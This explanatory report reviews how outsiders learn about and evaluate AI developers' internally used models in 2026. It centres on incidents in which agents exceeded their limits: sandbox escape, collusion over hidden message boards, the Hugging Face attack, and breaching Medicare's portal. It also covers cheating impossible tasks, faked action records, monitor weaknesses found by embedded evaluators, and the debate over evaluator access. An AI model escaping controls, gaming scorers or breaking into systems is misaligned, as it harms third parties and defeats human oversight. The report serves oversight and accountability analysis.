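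METR has also published a proposal for future assessments, which would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research. Developers would still have to agree to take part.

The delay matters because METR expected the pilot's findings to become outdated quickly. It warned in May that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The most recent independent comparison of internal AI use at the four companies still describes the models and safeguards they had in March.

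## The 2026 incidents that exposed unreleased models

The public learned of several unreleased AI models in 2026 because the models had interfered with other organisations' computers. Such incidents are useful evidence because they can expose models that developers never planned to mention, whereas METR's pilot could assess only the models that companies agreed to share. But a victim may not know which model was responsible, or even that anything happened, so outsiders still depend heavily on the developer's account.

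### What the agents did to Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, which tests how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

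Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials for its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI gives these figures in its technical report of 26 August.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions more. Either way, they gained nothing, because they already had a way to produce the right answers. They expected that the scorer might check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

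OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or its significance.

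Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring worked to some extent, since it produced alerts before the attack. If OpenAI had said in June that it monitored its research systems, that would have been true, but outsiders would have learned little about whether anyone would stop a test after an alert.

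### How the two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, according to a company timeline relayed by Dubach. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement.

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct what had happened, but it still could not identify the model. It suggested that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost control of its own test.

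OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a cluster. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service.

When OpenAI asked about these credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

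California alleges that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, but OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation that led to its agents. OpenAI still needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack through the server name. Without that clue, it would have depended on OpenAI to come forward.

The public learned that IM1, the main attacker, was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A small number of staff used it for research. The technical report also revealed another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On 19 July, agents running this model found material left over from the attack and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers.

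### Six days inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to look at more data, for a total of six days.

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query IM1, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

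This made it important to know what OpenAI had left out. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which the investigators already had.

The investigators tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough to support this, because if missing agents had written 5% of the messages, the sample would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of those messages.

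This method is the same as tracing shipping records back to a ledger. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. OpenAI also copied the messages on 20 July, after the agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had done so but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

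The investigators also had far too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. If they did nothing but read, three people working 12-hour days for six days could have read about four transcripts of that length.

They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case they missed a large amount of data, and in another they invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not clearly say that this was deceptive.

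GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators checked what they could by hand. Their broad findings, such as the number of agents involved, are more reliable than their accounts of individual agents' reasoning.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover the earlier message boards or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Redwood Research lists other excluded subjects, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Their findings support OpenAI's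 account of the agents' behaviour, but they are not an audit of that report.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used IM1, which an outsider would need to know to judge the model's internal use.

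*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) concludes that limited access and capacity constrained the investigation. Both could improve, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised evaluators deeper access. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

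### The GitHub post and the Medicare portal

The model that disproved the geometry conjecture misbehaved while OpenAI was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model faster. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed them instead of OpenAI's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions.

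OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the model's work, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The result was therefore public long before OpenAI explained, on 20 July, how it had become public. OpenAI had already resumed internal use of the model several weeks earlier, after pausing it and adding safeguards.

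On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and Medicare didn't notice.

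OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, during the review of its models' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

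The damage appears to have been minor. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The case shows how OpenAI was using an agent, but these accounts do not identify the model behind it, so they add little to what outsiders know about which models OpenAI uses internally.

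On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached other organisations: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As at OpenAI, an account of a failed test revealed an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues cite incidents at both companies as evidence that agents escaped weak controls before any outsider had properly examined them.

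### Who knew, and when

The dates for the OpenAI cases are clear enough to compare:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim or a government knew | When the public knew | Who found out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | Other entrants saw the post before OpenAI closed it | 20 July | Unclear |
| Message board on OpenAI's systems | From 12 May | Late May, but only one team | No outside victim | By 26 August | OpenAI |
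| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 13 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |

The date of the GitHub post is an estimate, counted back from the minimum delay of ten weeks that Transformer reported.

The public learned fastest about the attack on Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and published an account. The attack was public knowledge five days after it began, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI admitted its involvement five days later. OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents only the day before.

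The Medicare break-in became public 98 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew about it. OpenAI then discovered it and took 30 days to tell Services Australia, and Albanese announced it 14 days later. A strict reporting deadline could have eliminated most of the last 44 days, but only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the Australian government, could have shortened the first 54.

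OpenAI may have moved faster on the Hugging Face attack because the victim had already gone public and called in law enforcement. That would also help explain the long silence about the GitHub post, which had no obvious victim. But there are only a few cases, and other explanations are possible. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious than the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI could confirm it by comparing credentials with the victim, whereas it found the Medicare break-in during a much wider review.

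### Internal use that causes no outside incident

These incidents prove that certain unreleased models existed and that particular controls failed. A regulator could use them to check a developer's declarations. An incident could reveal a model that the developer should have included in its list of internal models but did not, although a period without incidents would not show that the list was complete.

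Outsiders learn about a model through a break-in only if the model's misbehaviour affects another organisation, somebody notices, and somebody traces the damage to the model and explains it publicly. If, for illustration, each step happened in half of the cases that reached it, the public would hear about one case of misbehaviour in eight. A model that never connects to an outside network has almost no chance of being discovered this way, however much harm it does inside the company.

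The evidence is therefore biased towards models that attack or contact other organisations. The public would probably learn nothing from incidents about a model that quietly corrupted its developer's safety research, or one that did the research well and greatly sped up the company's progress. OpenAI's agents captured a server in late June, and this became public as part of the history of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had never left OpenAI's systems, the public might not have heard about it.

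Counts of disclosed incidents have the same weakness as METR's collection of 44, because they depend on how hard each company looks. The Medicare break-in happened more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only because the attack prompted a thorough review.

OpenAI's response shows how hard it can be to account for every internal model. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work involving IM1's family of models. On 29 July, they found another version still running and shut that down too.

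## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. One working at OpenAI might have found that leftover version of IM1 before OpenAI's staff did. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy institute GovAI, note that earlier outside tests mostly reached models through an external interface before release. A tester using such an interface cannot see what a model does for the company's own engineers or whether anybody is monitoring it. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because it doesn't have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet.

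### The first pilots

In March 2026, METR sent one researcher to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had fixed some of them by 25 March, and none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. METR thought one weakness would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester outside the company would probably have missed it.

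Anthropic received a 26-page report on the exercise. Some of METR's staff saw a redacted version, and the public got only a general description. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the unfixed weaknesses mattered.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August, alongside the Hugging Face investigation. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they too found new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or bypass security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

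OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public later received a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The findings described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, at least three months before the summary was published, and OpenAI had been expanding the system during the exercise.

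These pilots are good evidence that embedding works, since one or two people found real faults within three weeks. They are not very reassuring about the monitoring, because if so little effort revealed several new weaknesses, a longer search would probably have found more.

### Promises in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow frontier model development and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

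Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

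The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed on 29 September, is much less demanding. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could plausibly claim to have met the auditor clause without giving an evaluator the same access as an employee.

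### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams.

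Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR's staff may also work with other developers, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them.

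An evaluator can count models without knowing their architecture, so this exclusion does little harm to an inventory. It matters more for assessing controls, because METR used such information in its four-company pilot to judge whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would work. An embedded evaluator who cannot see it has to rely on Anthropic's own judgment of whether those monitors would work.

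Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. The six METR employees have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also prevents most of METR from checking the work.

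Even narrow categories of permitted redactions can remove a lot of information. According to Clubic, Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. Readers would need these details, among others, to check whether a list of models was complete. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on AI-accelerated research without needing a veto.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. The third level adds employee-level access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give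 SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

### Accenture and the dispute over independence

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, almost a month before the METR announcement. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out", as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports.

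Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Their minimum conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds.

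Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, which the letter's conditions do not rule out as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The joint business group is the bigger problem because a harsh report on Anthropic's safety could hurt Accenture's sales of Anthropic's technology, even if its evaluation fee never changed. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long run.

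David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reports. This addresses funding but not personal ties. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of its independence, but Anthropic still chose its own examiner and could presumably choose a different one next time.

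### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research and METR, as well as with Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. What each assessor receives depends on its task.

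Apollo's agreement is the one most directly concerned with internal deployment. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors, by testing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
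- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI and Apollo agree on which models and periods the assessment covers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

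*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that contradicts its own account. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions. It plans two public reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence.

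METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample versions of the model from different stages of training, and read records of what the model did. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the company's monitoring again.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the four agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in models that have finished their main training. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member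 of Transluce's team. It covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

Transluce controls the content of its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. For example, if Transluce discovered that an unreleased model routinely deceives its users inside OpenAI, it would have to leave this out of its public report. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings.

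Goodfire's task looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny. Its researchers will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

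### The argument over "employee-like access"

Many AI safety researchers think these agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo called employee-equivalent access necessary in September but has accepted a narrower arrangement as a first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

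Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

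OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

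Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on so much. By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement isn't truly independent either, because Anthropic chose METR and decided what to exclude. Mowshowitz's view of the November agreements is fairer. He welcomes valuable work by credible assessors, which nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge when it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which is much easier to satisfy.

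### The two arrangements on GovAI's seven questions

In September, before either company had announced its terms with METR, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any embedded assessment has to settle. The table compares their recommendations with Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's four agreements.

| Question | Recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
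|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | Selected questions about alignment and monitoring |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | Roughly what risk-assessment teams can see, with three exclusions | Selected models and records; OpenAI approves Apollo's staff contacts |
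| How long does it last? | Continuously | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | While the METR team is in place | Agreed periods; Transluce intends to return in early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Binding agreements, and separation from METR's other work | Different terms for each assessor |
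| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | No company veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Reports after redaction; Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Where do serious concerns go? | A responsible senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | METR can object to redactions publicly | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |

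Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to the recommendations on access, duration and publication. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is better on escalation, because it names a committee that will see the full findings and that Transluce can approach directly.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to receive any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. After each report, the developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report on its progress. This would have helped after the first OpenAI pilot, when the evaluators could only repeat the company's assurance that it had fixed the faults.

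They acknowledge that under a voluntary scheme, a company that admits evaluators may expose itself to lawsuits and bad publicity that it could avoid by refusing. One way they mention to reassure nervous developers is an exit clause that lets a company withdraw before evaluators publish. Such a clause would probably attract more companies, but the option to withdraw is a weakness, which METR's four-company pilot also had.

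### What an embedded evaluator can establish

Embedded evaluators can investigate controls more easily than the other two subjects, because they can attack a safeguard and see whether it holds. Evaluators did this in both monitoring pilots. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, regardless of what the developer has documented, but a failed attack proves much less, since the evaluator may have run out of time or ideas. Evaluators who stay can also retest a safeguard after the developer says it has fixed it, which METR and Redwood had not done at OpenAI when they published.

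An evaluator can learn a lot about how agents are used by reading their records and comparing them with what staff describe. Proving that something never happened is much harder, as with Apollo's third claim. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal agent sessions and finds no attempted subversion. Assuming it would recognise an attempt, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 involved any. If agents had run a million sessions, nearly 1,000 of them could still have involved attempts. The result would also apply only to the models and periods that OpenAI had agreed to include.

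Evaluators with the same access as a developer's risk-assessment team can inventory roughly the models that team can see. This is much better than relying on a list the developer has prepared for outsiders. But METR may miss a model that managers hide from their own risk team or that the team has never heard of. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used IM1, so an employee with ordinary access might have known little about it.

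### Could six people find a missing model?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer at all. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, since the Hugging Face investigators could not themselves read the transcripts from even one incident.

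Finding an omitted model is a narrower task, and six people could reasonably attempt it. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical employees, and 20 of them use a model missing from its list. If the evaluators interviewed 100 employees at random and asked which models they had used that month, they would have a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If only half of the 20 were willing to mention the model, the chance of hearing about it would fall to 40%. With one-hour interviews split evenly among the six evaluators, each would spend less than 17 hours interviewing.

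Under Apollo's terms, this method would fail if OpenAI left all 20 off its approved list, no matter how many people Apollo interviewed. OpenAI might leave them off for an innocent reason, such as listing only people who work on the models under review. Evaluators who want to test completeness therefore need to choose whom they interview, and employees need to be able to speak with them privately. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement.

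Computing logs offer a better check. As calculated earlier, a random sample of 1,000 chip-hours would probably reveal even a small group of hidden agents on a cluster of 100,000 chips, if the evaluator could determine what each chip was doing. If each chip-hour took 15 minutes to check, the sample would take 250 hours, or about a week for six people. A much larger company would need a larger sample, but being able to see the complete log and check it against outside records would still matter more than the number of evaluators.

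METR could attempt this at Anthropic if its access covers those records, although it might not be able to publish the computing figures. Nothing announced suggests that it has tried. OpenAI's four assessors study models that the company has already agreed to show them, and none has the task of checking whether its list of internal models is complete.

### Who finds out when a developer refuses access

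Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights are useful because readers who learn that OpenAI refused to show particular records know where the next evaluator, or a regulator, should look.

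However, evaluators won't request a model that nobody has told them about, so they will have no refusal to report, and readers won't know the model was left out. To reduce this problem, evaluators could use a questionnaire like METR's from 2025 to ask the developer whether it has disclosed every frontier model in internal use, and then publish the answer.

Under its rules on internal-only models, Transluce may be able to disclose that OpenAI refused it access to such a model, but not what it found in one that OpenAI did share. The Safety and Security Committee would know of those findings, but the public would not. The committee oversees OpenAI on behalf of the foundation's board and has no duty under this agreement to pass what it learns to a government. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious concerns to go to a government body when other mechanisms have failed, but they describe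 this as a later step, once embedded assessments have matured.

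## Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

An employee can tell evaluators about a model they have never heard of. Suppose a developer leaves a model off its list, keeps it away from outside networks and logs its work as an ordinary experiment. No victim would report it, and the computing power it used could fall within the margin of error of an outside estimate. The engineers who trained it and the colleagues who used it would still know about it, and they may be the only people who could tell anyone.

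Employees also notice weak controls early. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep to the release schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, on 31 August.

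But employees often stay silent. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew about this for months, as some of its staff must have, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is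 safe enough to use.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Balesni had pressed AI companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide a model's written reasoning from the people monitoring it. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent a version to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending it.

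On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

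### What OpenAI, the researchers and METR say

OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the company had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three dismissed researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces their statement. OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what information was involved. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did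 not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they deny being The Information's source and say they acted within the company's working norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

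Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

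Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not explain what it did object to.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. METR and Redwood told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. Greenblatt, whom METR contracted for the Hugging Face investigation and has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. His denial leaves open whether any of the three told him something that OpenAI's rules forbade them to share.

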